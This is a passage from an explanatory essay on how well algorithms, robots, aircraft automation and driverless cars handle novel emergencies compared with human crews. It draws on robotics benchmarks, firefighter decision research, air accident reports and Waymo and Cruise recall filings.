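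6. When its thinking time ran out, it played the move it had tried most often.

The bonus leads AlphaGo to try improbable moves. Apart from a constant factor, it is P × √N / (1 + *n*), where P is the move's probability from the first stage of training, N is the number of tries so far and *n* is how many of them went to that move. Suppose AlphaGo has made 100,000 tries, and half went to a favourite move with P = 0.5. The favourite's bonus is 0.5 × 316 / 50,001, or about 0.003. A move with P = 0.0001 that it has never tried gets 0.0001 × 316, or about 0.03, ten times as much. If a few tries of that move then go well, AlphaGo tries it more because of the move's own score.

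DeepMind reported that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing move 37 at about one in 10,000. The move was an example of what Boden calls exploratory creativity, since the rules of Go stayed the same. Each step of AlphaGo's computation was algorithmic, and no programmer had chosen the move.

Two games later, Lee made a move that AlphaGo had rated almost as improbable, and AlphaGo answered badly at move 79. According to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, the program's estimate of its chance of winning was still around 70% at that point and collapsed only at about move 87, and Lee went on to win the game.

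### A robot with a damaged leg

In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues applied search to a situation closer to an emergency. They damaged a six-legged walking robot in five ways, such as by removing a leg, and gave it no information about the damage.

Most of the search had taken place beforehand, in a simulation of the undamaged robot. The researchers classified gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, using five levels from 0% to 100%. Five levels for each of six feet make 5⁶ = 15,625 kinds of gait. An algorithm varied the gaits at random and kept the fastest it found of each kind. After about 40 million simulated trials, it had found gaits of roughly 13,000 kinds, including one in which no foot ever touched the ground because the robot had turned over and walked on its elbows.

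After the damage, the robot tried a gait that was fast according to the map and measured its actual speed. Suppose the map predicted 0.30 metres per second and the robot managed 0.05. It would then lower its estimates for similar gaits, which probably relied on the same leg, and try a gait from another part of the map. If that one reached 0.24 and the best estimate for any untested gait was 0.25, the robot would stop searching, because its rule was to stop once a measured speed was at least 90% of the best remaining estimate. The robot found a working gait within two minutes for all five kinds of damage.

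Nobody had prepared these gaits for a broken leg, and the robot didn't have to diagnose the fault. But the gaits were already in its memory, so one could argue about whether they were new to it. Much the same is true of a hiker who sprains an ankle and starts hopping, since the hiker has hopped before for other reasons. The more practical limit is that the robot was on a flat floor, where it could make a few bad attempts safely. On a narrow ledge, it might have fallen on the first try.

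### Blocking the obvious solution

Cully's robot needed a new way to do something it could already do. *RoboWits* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robots could also solve small physical puzzles and find another solution after the scene changed. The simulated two-armed robot is given only the goal. In one task, it has to take a cube out of a container too narrow for its gripper. The expected solution is to lift the container and pour the cube out.

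There are 30 original tasks, which Lin and colleagues call seeds, and 170 variants, making 200 in all. Software agents built on AI models wrote the tasks, checked them, and made three kinds of change:

- A *pivot* blocks the known solution and makes another one possible. If the container is stuck to the table, a long spoon may allow the robot to scoop the cube out, or a cup of water may allow it to float the cube to the top.
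- A *trap* introduces an object that looks useful but isn't, such as a spoon too big for the opening.
- An *add* puts irrelevant objects on the table.

Three people controlled the simulated arms remotely on a random sample of 60 tasks and solved every one. Their average number of attempts ranged from 1.5 on tasks with added clutter to 2.5 on pivots.

Lin and colleagues trained π0, π0.5 and ACT, policies that other researchers had already tested in changed surroundings, on 50 human demonstrations of each seed task and none of the variants. They also built a policy on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, and gave it no demonstrations. It received the same instructions and camera images as the others and controlled the arms in the same way. The main results cover ten of the 30 seed tasks and their variants:

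| Policy | Success on seed tasks | Success on changed tasks | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra policy | 35.0% | 27.7% | 21% |
| π0 | 13.4% | 9.3% | 31% |
| π0.5 | 12.2% | 8.2% | 33% |
| ACT | 7.2% | 4.9% | 32% |

The untrained Astra policy did about three times as well on changed tasks as the best trained policy, but it still failed on nearly three-quarters of them. After the changes, its success rate fell only from 90% to 87% at lining up blocks, but from 60% to 20% at covering a pot with the right lid. When it had to balance a ball on a tower, it often ignored the rings that would have held the ball, and it never succeeded.

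Cost limited the Astra policy to ten attempts at each seed task and five at each variant. The 35% figure comes from 100 seed attempts and could easily be off by four points in either direction, so part of the 7.3-point drop may be due to chance. The policy's lead over the others is much too large to be due to chance. The drop for π0 and π0.5 is also well supported, because it reappeared when Lin and colleagues repeated the tests three times.

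The average for changed tasks combines those that only add irrelevant clutter with pivots, which block a solution and require another method. With one irrelevant object on the table, π0 succeeded 13.3% of the time and π0.5 15.0%. On pivots, they succeeded 2.0% and 3.7% of the time, so these two policies almost never found and completed another method. Lin and colleagues don't give this breakdown for Astra, so we can't tell from its 27.7% how often it improvised.

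Lin and colleagues also examined 100 failures on pivots and traps. In 63% of the pivot failures and 70% of the trap failures, the policy tried something that could not have worked, such as pushing repeatedly at an object fixed to the table. Poor reasoning could explain these attempts, but Lin and colleagues caution that a policy may also choose a hopeless action because it lacks the motor skill for a good one. For example, one pivot requires scooping, which none of the demonstrations included.

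To separate choosing an action from carrying it out, the researchers gave the older model GPT-4o the exact state of every object and assumed that each action it chose would work perfectly. It solved 60.8% of seed tasks and 44.4% of changed ones. When an ordinary scripted controller had to carry out its choices, those figures fell to 7.0% and 4.8%, so execution accounts for a large part of the difficulty. But even with perfect actions, GPT-4o never solved the seed version of a task in which water had to get from a fixed pitcher into a mug. The solution is to drop something heavy into the pitcher so that it overflows.

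The planner with perfect actions succeeded more often when it chose each action after observing the result of the last one than when it made the whole plan at the start. Its success rate was 27.4 percentage points higher on seed tasks and 29.3 points higher on changed ones. Lin and colleagues did not test whether Astra would gain as much.

All these results come from simulation, but Lin and colleagues repeated three tasks on a real robot, using π0 trained on 200 demonstrations of each. π0 did somewhat better on the seed tasks than in simulation, and its success again fell sharply on the variants.

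### Choosing a substitute tool

Puzzles like the cube in the container often require seeing that an object can serve an unusual purpose. *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues, 2026) breaks this into steps that a robot can carry out. The robot can already pull a puck towards itself with a toy hockey stick. When the stick is missing, it has to choose a substitute from objects such as a walking cane, a selfie stick and two crowbars.

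1. A model that processes images and text suggests features of the stick that might matter, such as its length or the angle of its blade.
2. Software makes altered copies of the virtual stick, changing one feature at a time, and the robot tries each copy in simulation.
3. The robot keeps the features that affect success and records which values work. The stick's length, the angle of its blade and its mass all mattered, but the width of the blade hardly did.
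4. The software reshapes the virtual stick until it matches each real object as closely as possible. If the resulting values are in the range that worked, the robot can use the object, and it works out where to grip it from the reshaped stick.

Akbulut and colleagues scored each method by how many of the suitable objects it placed at the top of its list. Their method found 90% of the tools that could pull the puck, 40% of those that could scoop sweets from a bowl, and 66.7% of the objects a four-legged robot could stand on to reach a shelf. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that has since been superseded, found 20%, 0% and 0% on the same three tasks when it chose from a photograph. An older vision model did as well as their method at choosing something to stand on.

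Using a cane to fetch a puck combines familiar things in a way that may be new to the robot. The method also partly answers Jaeger's argument that an algorithm can't search for what is relevant until someone has defined where to look. A general model proposes features that might be relevant, and simulated experiments reject the bad proposals. But the experiments can't recover a feature the model never proposed. The model missed about 4% of the features that mattered in these ordinary tasks, and it could well miss more in a situation unlike anything in its training data.

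The method is also slow. It took about 12 seconds to judge each object for pulling or scooping and about 120 seconds to judge each one for standing on. At that rate, judging all eight candidates for the shelf would take 16 minutes, though Akbulut and colleagues had not tried to make the program fast. Differences between simulation and reality caused two wrong judgements out of 24, one of them about a toy shoe that bent. When an object fails in this way, the robot tries the next one on its list.

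### Games without instructions

The robots in these experiments had a set goal. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of machine reasoning, released ARC-AGI-3 to test how machines do without one. It consists of small interactive environments with no instructions. A player has to work out what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win from the effects of its own actions. People can solve all the environments.

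The best frontier model scored 0.50% at the release. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and six weeks later, on 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. The September score comes from the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games), which is the fairest basis for comparing companies. Astra scored 99.9% the same day on another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The harness can therefore affect performance about as much as the model itself.

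These results are strong evidence against the claim that algorithms can't cope with a problem without being told its rules. They don't show that a robot could do the same in a collapsing building, because the environments are simple grids with few possible actions, and a player that loses can start again.

### When there is only one attempt

An algorithm is much more likely to find a solution if it can fail safely and try again. If a program solves a mathematical problem in 30% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one correct solution in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If the solutions are formal proofs, another program can check every step and pick out a correct one. A robot with the same 30% success rate at crossing a weak floor gets only one attempt and falls through 70% of the time.

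Ten attempts help less if they all fail for the same reason. A policy that keeps pushing a container that is fixed in place won't succeed by pushing it ten more times. But a mathematician or a game player at least has time to study the failures and try something else.

A robot can try some plans without the risk of real failure by testing them in simulation, as Akbulut's robot did. The simulator then takes the place of the proof checker, but it is much less reliable. Suppose a robot tests 1,000 plans, two of which would work in reality. Both pass in simulation, but so do 1% of the bad plans, or about ten. The simulator is right about 99% of the plans, yet only two of the twelve that pass would work, so a robot that picks one of them at random has a one-in-six chance of success. The odds get worse as good plans get rarer. In an unfamiliar emergency, good plans may be rare, and the simulator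 is also likely to make more mistakes, since people may not know how strong the floor is or what is burning.

Emergencies also leave little time to search for a solution, whereas AlphaGo and Lee each had two hours per game, plus extra one-minute periods. Engineers can do some of the search in advance, as Cully and colleagues did with their map of gaits. Training can serve the same purpose. DeepMind's first network, playing instantly without looking ahead, won 85% of its games against Pachi, an established Go program that did search. But such preparation helps less in an emergency unlike anything in the training data.

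Choosing each action after observing the result of the last one helped the GPT-4o planner a lot, but it works only if the robot can still recover from a mistake. A robot can sometimes ensure this by first testing an action with little risk, such as pressing on a floorboard before stepping on it or pulling on a rope before hanging from it. Other actions can't be tested this way. For example, opening a door to see what is behind it can feed fresh air to a fire, and it may then be too late to close the door again.

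## How much of a good emergency response is creative?

Experienced fire commanders seldom invent anything at a fire. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, asked 26 of them, who had served for 23 years on average, about 32 difficult incidents, nearly all of them fires. Each officer told the story of an incident from start to finish. The interviewers then went back over it to find the decision points, the moments when the officer could have done something else. They found 156 and sorted them by how the officer had made the choice:

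- In 127 cases (81%), the officer recognised the situation as typical of a kind he knew and took the action that usually went with it.
- In 18 (12%), he compared two or more options.
- In 11 (7%), the situation was unfamiliar and he had to construct a response.

Klein and colleagues turned these findings into the *recognition-primed decision model*. Recognising a type of fire gives a commander a goal, some signs to watch for and a usual course of action. In a later account published by the USDA Forest Service, the researchers explain that commanders quickly thought of one option, checked whether it would work, and used it if it seemed viable. The commanders told the researchers that they had never made decisions.

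One officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire, at the back. The water had little effect, and the house was becoming very hot and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the fire was in the basement. He attributed the decision to a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water didn't fit the pattern of a normal house fire. Noticing this took great skill, but leaving the building was a standard response.

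The percentages depend on the officers' memories, and some of the incidents had happened more than five years earlier. The interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives, and they did not formally check whether two people would sort the same decision in the same way. An officer who thought of something new in seconds might later remember it as obvious. In 2015 Sabrina Cohen-Hatton and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using helmet cameras to film British commanders at 33 incidents. The commanders usually went from taking in information to acting with no visible planning stage. This fits Klein's model, though the cameras couldn't record options that a commander silently rejected.

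In 2009 Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a long-time sceptic of expert intuition, agreed that it can be trusted only when situations follow regular patterns and people have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. Machine-learning systems need much the same conditions.

Invention was more common where the officers lacked experience. One fire, at an oil pumping station, took a week to contain and was unlike anything the local crews had fought. They had to construct a response at 4 of its 22 decision points (18%), compared with 7 of 134 (5%) in the other incidents. These numbers are small, and the crews at the long fire also had more time to think. Even if few decisions call for invention, many emergencies may include one that does, since the eleven constructed responses could have been spread over as many as eight of the 32 incidents.

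### United 232

On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines flight 232, a three-engined DC-10, broke apart in cruise. Fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems, which move the surfaces that steer the aircraft. The crew had no checklist for this because the designers had considered the three systems too unlikely to fail together.

The first steps were routine. According to AirlineGeeks' *30 Years Later* (2019), Captain Al Haynes called for the engine shutdown checklist, and while working through it the second officer noticed that the hydraulic pressure had fallen to zero. The aircraft was rolling to the right, and moving the controls had no effect. The crew then closed the left engine's throttle and fully opened the right one, which swung the nose to the left and slowly levelled the wings.

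Nobody had prepared that action, but it worked. Pilots know that uneven thrust turns an aircraft, because they practise correcting the turn with the rudder after an engine failure. Haynes's crew used this normally unwanted effect to steer, which is a good example of what Boden calls combining familiar ideas.

Much of what followed was procedure or training, such as declaring an emergency and accepting directions to Sioux City. *DC10, Sioux City USA, 1989* describes how Dennis Fitch, an off-duty training captain, helped the crew by controlling the flight path with the two remaining throttles. This was hard because adding power also raised the nose, and the aircraft kept slowly climbing and descending. Fitch had reportedly tried something similar in a simulator after a Japanese airliner lost its hydraulics in 1985. If so, the method was not entirely new to him, but Haynes's crew had already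 found it themselves.

The aircraft crashed while landing, about 44 minutes after the engine failed. *United Airlines Flight 232 McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10*, a summary by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, reports that 111 of the 296 people on board died. In later simulator trials, pilots could control the speed, the direction or the touchdown point, but hardly ever all three at once. The investigators concluded that nobody could have landed the damaged aircraft safely on a runway. Without the crew's improvisation, probably no one would have survived.

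### US Airways 1549

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 hit a flock of geese about 2,800 feet above New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The NTSB's 2010 report gives the crew's actions to the second, so we can sort the main ones:

| Seconds after the birds hit | Action | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Captain switches on the engine ignition | Checklist step, done from memory |
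| 10 | Captain starts a backup generator | Checklist step, done early |
| 12 | Captain takes over the controls | Trained routine |
| 17 | Captain calls for the checklist for losing both engines | Trained routine |
| 39 | First officer begins the checklist | Checklist |
| 54 | Captain tells the controller they may end up in the Hudson River | Judgement |
| 120 | Captain tells the passengers to brace | Trained routine |
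| 158 | Crew extends the flaps to position 2 | Judgement (the checklist calls for 3) |
| 212 | Aircraft lands on the river | Taught in class, never practised |

Somebody had prepared most of these steps in advance. The most important exception was the choice of the river, since the checklist left the crew to pick the best place to come down. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, judged that LaGuardia and Teterboro airports were out of reach and that only the Hudson was "long enough, smooth enough, and wide enough". The river landing was creative in the sense used here, since it was new to him, nobody had prepared it, and all 155 people survived. But he chose the river by comparing a few flat surfaces, which took much less imagination than steering with the throttles.

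The checklist and training fitted the situation badly. Airbus had designed the checklist for engine failures above 20,000 feet. US Airways pilots practised such failures from 25,000 feet, in a simulator session where one engine always restarted. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that were too damaged to recover, and the crew never reached the second and third parts of the checklist.

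The investigators also tested whether the aircraft could have reached a runway. In a simulator, pilots who knew what was coming turned towards an airport as soon as the engines failed. They landed successfully in 8 of 15 valid runs: 5 of 7 attempts at one LaGuardia runway, 2 of 6 at another and 1 of 2 at Teterboro. The attempt failed when a pilot waited 35 seconds before turning, to allow for the time a real crew needs to understand the damage and decide what to do.

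Engineers later gave the same problem to a flight-planning program. It could find a route to LaGuardia if the turn began within about 16 seconds, and it planned each route in under a second. A machine might therefore have been able to turn back in time, an option the crew lost while they were finding out what had happened. But that would have required establishing almost at once that neither engine would recover, and the aircraft's sensors couldn't show that. Sullenberger called turning back an "irrevocable choice", and a failed attempt would have ended in a crowded city.

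The NTSB thought the success came mostly from fortunate circumstances, among them good visibility, calm water, a very experienced crew and boats close by.

### Air France 447

The crew of Air France flight 447 needed less ingenuity than either of the American crews. On 1 June 2009, their Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes, and the autopilot disconnected. The speed readings were wrong for only about a minute, and the rest of the aircraft was working. Airbus had a procedure for unreliable airspeed. The crew could have kept the aircraft flying safely by leaving the nose angle and engine power where they were.

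Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. Pilots learn early in their training to recover from a stall by lowering the nose. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

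The prepared response would have been enough, so the co-pilots didn't need to improvise better. They had practised for unreliable airspeed only at low altitude, and it happened to them in cruise. The crew of flight 1549 had practised losing both engines only at high altitude, and lost them at low altitude. People, like learned systems, can fail when a familiar fault appears in unfamiliar conditions.

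The accident doesn't show that a machine would have done better. The autopilot stopped working before the crew made their mistakes, and the warning system made matters worse. Its software ignored speed readings below 60 knots, so the stall warning stopped when the aircraft was flying at its slowest and resumed when the pilot lowered the nose. The crew's failure was also unusual. French investigators studied thirteen earlier flights on which similar Airbuses had lost their airspeed readings, and none had crashed.

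### Garmin's Autoland

Garmin, which makes aircraft instruments, built Autoland to land an aircraft when nobody on board can fly it. The Air Current and heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* describe how it works:

1. A pilot or passenger presses a button. The system can also start by itself if the pilot seems unable to act, or after a sustained emergency descent, which another Garmin system begins when cabin pressure falls too low.
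2. It levels the wings and holds the speed, or climbs if high ground is near, while it calculates where to go.
3. It compares airports by factors such as runway length, wind, rain, fuel and obstacles, and plots a route.
4. A synthetic voice tells controllers and other pilots where the aircraft is and where it will land.
5. It flies the approach, touches down, follows the centre line, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines so that rescuers can approach.

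Autoland first did all this in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, the day of the San Francisco blackout. A King Air B200 from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers, suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. The system started automatically, chose an airport near Denver and landed there 36 minutes after take-off.

Both pilots were conscious, according to a statement by the operator in King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. But Autoland's radio message included the words "pilot incapacitation", and early news stories repeated this, including AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*. The pilots had put on oxygen masks straight away and then decided to leave Autoland on. They were in cloud over mountains, ice was forming, and they didn't know why the pressure had dropped.

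Garmin and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had assumed when they certified the system that the pilots would be unable to act. The standard radio message was based on that assumption, so it was false in this case. One of the pilots also said over the radio that they could talk only on the emergency frequency. The designers had foreseen a loss of pressure but had given less thought to a crew who were awake and wanted to speak to controllers, though this caused no harm this time.

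One landing can't show how reliable Autoland is, especially with two pilots ready to take over. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* reported that the FAA was investigating, but neither the FAA nor the NTSB appears to have published findings since. Autoland chooses only among airports, so it could not have chosen to land on the Hudson. It also can't break off a landing and try again, as a pilot would if a truck drove onto the runway.

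Within those limits, a fixed procedure handled a dangerous situation without any creativity. People can sometimes do the same job without training. In 2024, a passenger landed another King Air after the pilot's cardiac arrest, according to the aviation news service AIN (2026). But few owners would want to rely on that, and by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland (Walsh, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, 2026).

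### How often emergencies call for invention

Nobody seems to have counted how many emergencies are like United 232, but pilots' reports give some idea. *A review of in-flight emergencies in the ASRS data base* describes 154 emergencies reported voluntarily to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Nearly half involved failures of aircraft systems, and nearly a quarter involved the engines. Designers expect such parts to fail sometimes, and airlines have checklists for many of these failures.

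A checklist doesn't guarantee a smooth response. *Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian and Barshi, 2003) examined 107 reports from 1999 and 2000. Only 22 described "textbook" emergencies, which generally had a single fault, a well-written checklist and plenty of practice. Crews handled 19 of those well, but at most six of the other 85.

This doesn't mean four in five emergencies call for creativity. One crew on the ground used a hydraulic-failure checklist written for use in flight, and the aircraft ran off the taxiway. Another landed with the wrong flap setting because the right one was hard to find in the checklist's text. Clearer instructions would have helped these crews more than ingenuity. Pilots also have less reason to report an emergency that went smoothly, so the sample probably contains too many difficult ones.

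Ganuthula searched 38,655 reports from 2012 to 2022 and found words for startle or surprise in 2,642 (6.8%) of them. The similarity to Klein's 7% is a coincidence, because Klein's figure counts decisions rather than reports. A surprised crew may also need only the usual checklist.

The evidence suggests that most emergencies don't need a new idea, but the exact share is unknown. Robots would probably do badly in emergencies that do need one, because π0 and π0.5 rarely found another method in *RoboWits* when the usual one was blocked.

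The creative share can also shrink as engineers learn from earlier emergencies. After United 232, NASA engineers wrote software that steers an aircraft with engine thrust alone. In 1995 a test pilot used it to land an MD-11, the successor to the DC-10, without the normal flight controls. A crew with that software would not have to invent a way to steer after losing their hydraulics, but the engineers wrote it only after other crews had faced the problem without it.

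## What have driverless cars done in situations they were not prepared for?

Driverless taxis encounter roadworks, floods and accident scenes every week. Their operators have to report crashes and safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, and the reports often describe what the software did as well as what happened.

No developer claims that its cars can drive anywhere. A car's *operational design domain* is the roads, weather and other conditions its developer designed it for. One car's domain might be the streets of Phoenix at up to 45 miles per hour, by day or night but not in snow. The software can easily enforce a limit it can look up on a map, but limits that depend on changing conditions are harder to enforce, because a street can be inside the domain at noon and flooded ten minutes later.

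If a driverless car can't complete its trip, it should reach a *minimal risk condition*, which is a stable stopped state. It may pull over to the kerb, or stop where it is if pulling over looks dangerous. "Minimal" means only that stopping should be less risky than carrying on. The remaining risk depends on where the car stops. It is hardly in anyone's way at the kerb of a quiet street, but it can delay fire engines if it stops outside their station.

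In an unusual situation, a driverless car may fail to recognise what is happening, recognise it but choose a bad action, or carry out a fallback that does harm. More training images of floods would help a car that mistakes a flood for wet tarmac, but not one that detects the flood and drives in anyway.

### Cruise, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. Then it began to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

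Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a minor collision because it clears the lane. Cruise told NHTSA that the software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, for which pulling over was the prepared response. The car therefore did harm by pulling over because it had misclassified the collision. A human driver who knew that someone had gone under the car would almost certainly have stayed put.

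Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so they would stay still after such a collision. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, a fleet would have a 61% chance (e^−0.5) of driving 5 million miles without one, so ordinary road testing could easily have missed the fault. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the accident, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

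### The San Francisco blackout

The Cruise taxi should have stayed still, but staying still caused most of the trouble with Waymo's cars in the blackout of 20 December 2025. The cars recognised the dark signals and were prepared to treat them as four-way stops, but they occasionally requested "a confirmation check" before going, according to the company statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Waymo said that its cars had successfully handled 7,000 dark signals, but that the outage had caused a spike in requests and some cars had waited in the road because its staff were slow to answer.

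A small team can normally answer such requests because few cars need help at the same moment. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and usually get 10. If an outage raises the number to 30, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 15 minutes for an answer. Waiting for confirmation, a cautious fallback for one car, did harm when many cars did it at once.

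Waymo blamed the city's gridlock mainly on the scale of the outage and the number of dark traffic signals. That may be right, since human drivers had to get through the same intersections. But the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* reports that people also had to move more than 60 Waymos, some of which were blocking first responders.

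Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told a public hearing in March 2026 that police had helped clear Waymos from at least four intersections. One of her staff had spent nearly an hour on hold with the company. The technology site Futurism also quotes Waymo's reply that first responders had asked to be able to move its cars, and that the company didn't want this to become the default.

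A driverless car can't determine from one dark traffic signal whether a bulb has broken or the whole city has lost power. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Waymo addressed this by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross affected junctions more decisively.

### Floodwater in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and kept driving. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood swept the car away.

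The car detected the danger but responded wrongly. Slowing down is the right response to a puddle, but a car's sensors detect the surface of water much more easily than its depth, so the software had to act on a probability. Suppose there was a 1 in 20 chance that the water was too deep, and that losing the car would cost 1,000 times as much as turning round. The expected cost of driving on would then be 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 times the cost of turning round. People make this mistake too, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention attributes more than half of the country's flood drownings to people driving into floodwater.

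Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. Such a recall is a formal notice of a defect, and the cars usually stay on the road while the company sends them new software. Waymo had no final repair for this defect, so it narrowed the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions the cars are allowed to drive in. It used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars off fast roads that were likely to flood.

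The restrictions only work if Waymo can predict where the water will be. Waymo applied them to every affected car on the day of the accident, but in May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's next recall, in June 2026, covered 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without anyone at the wheel. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 incidents. In six, on two days in April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones. Waymo classed these as recognition failures. In the other seven, all on 18 May, cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes.

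Waymo said the May incidents may have happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, because it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. In the second case, the software could recognise the zone and still choose badly. For example, a car might cross a line of cones to get away from a truck drifting towards it. That would make sense if the cones were just another obstacle, but they usually mean that people may be on foot beyond them.

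CBS News quotes a passenger, Elliot Slade, whose Waymo drove through a construction zone in May. He remembered construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and said the car sped up. Police chased it until it left the highway.

Waymo sent the software fix to its cars between 16 and 29 June. The new software was better at recognising construction zones and gave them more priority. It also slowed the car whenever it detected a possible construction zone, instead of waiting to confirm one.

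### Emergency scenes

On 8 July, NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders. It had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" at the limit of what designers need to plan for. NHTSA also said in its press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, that it had begun work on national performance standards for driverless cars.

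A large fleet can regularly encounter events that a single driver rarely sees. Waymo was providing over half a million trips a week by spring 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. If one trip in 10,000 passes an emergency scene, the fleet will pass more than 50 of them a week. In Austin, the day before the San Francisco hearing, a Waymo froze across a street and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. Futurism reports that the ambulance driver had to reverse and take another route.

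The letter gives no totals, so readers can't tell from it how often the cars fail at such scenes. The failures it lists are weak evidence that machines lack creativity, because designers could have prepared for nearly all of them and mostly thought they had. For example, firefighters put out cones and flares so that drivers will notice them, and the right response is to keep away.

### The November ban and recalls

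On 5 November 2026, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo tried to get past the California Highway Patrol during a traffic break on a San Francisco freeway, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. In a traffic break, police cars with their lights on zigzag slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, usually so crews can clear the road ahead.

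In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind because a police officer swerving with the lights on probably didn't want him to race. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake. It isn't clear whether the software failed to recognise the police cars as a barrier or recognised them and still tried to pass. Of all these cases, this one comes closest to demanding something new of a driver, since Hogan had to work out what an unfamiliar manoeuvre meant, although the action he then needed to take was ordinary.

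On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on California's freeways. It noted that the new incidents came after Waymo's corrective action for those in May. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the company also suspended freeway service in other states but kept driving on California's surface streets.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 cars. The recall for closed freeway lanes lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None of the eleven caused a collision or an injury. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, in *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, reports that Waymo had restricted the cars' operation on 6 November to keep them out of closed lanes, so the last three incidents happened despite the restriction. At the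 end of November, Waymo was still working on a repair and its freeway trips were still suspended.

The other recall followed a collision on 8 May at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car. Once the intersection looked clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

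The car had recognised and obeyed the signal, but its software dropped the instruction when the officer was out of sight. A system that acts only on what its sensors currently detect won't wait for someone they no longer detect. It needs to store the instruction until the officer gives a new signal. It also needs a way to tell that the officer has left for good, or it will wait forever. Waymo knew of no other collision from this fault and finished updating its cars on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

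### The crash statistics

Despite these failures, Waymo's cars appear to injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. In June 2026 Waymo claimed on its website that its cars had 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and by September its figure was 95%. It also claimed that over 170 million driverless miles its cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, meaning they had 92% fewer of these crashes.

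Waymo computed these figures itself, using an estimate of how often people would have crashed on similar roads. That estimate can be wrong. For instance, many minor collisions are never reported to the police, whereas a driverless car records nearly every bump. The problem is smaller for serious injuries, which seldom go unreported.

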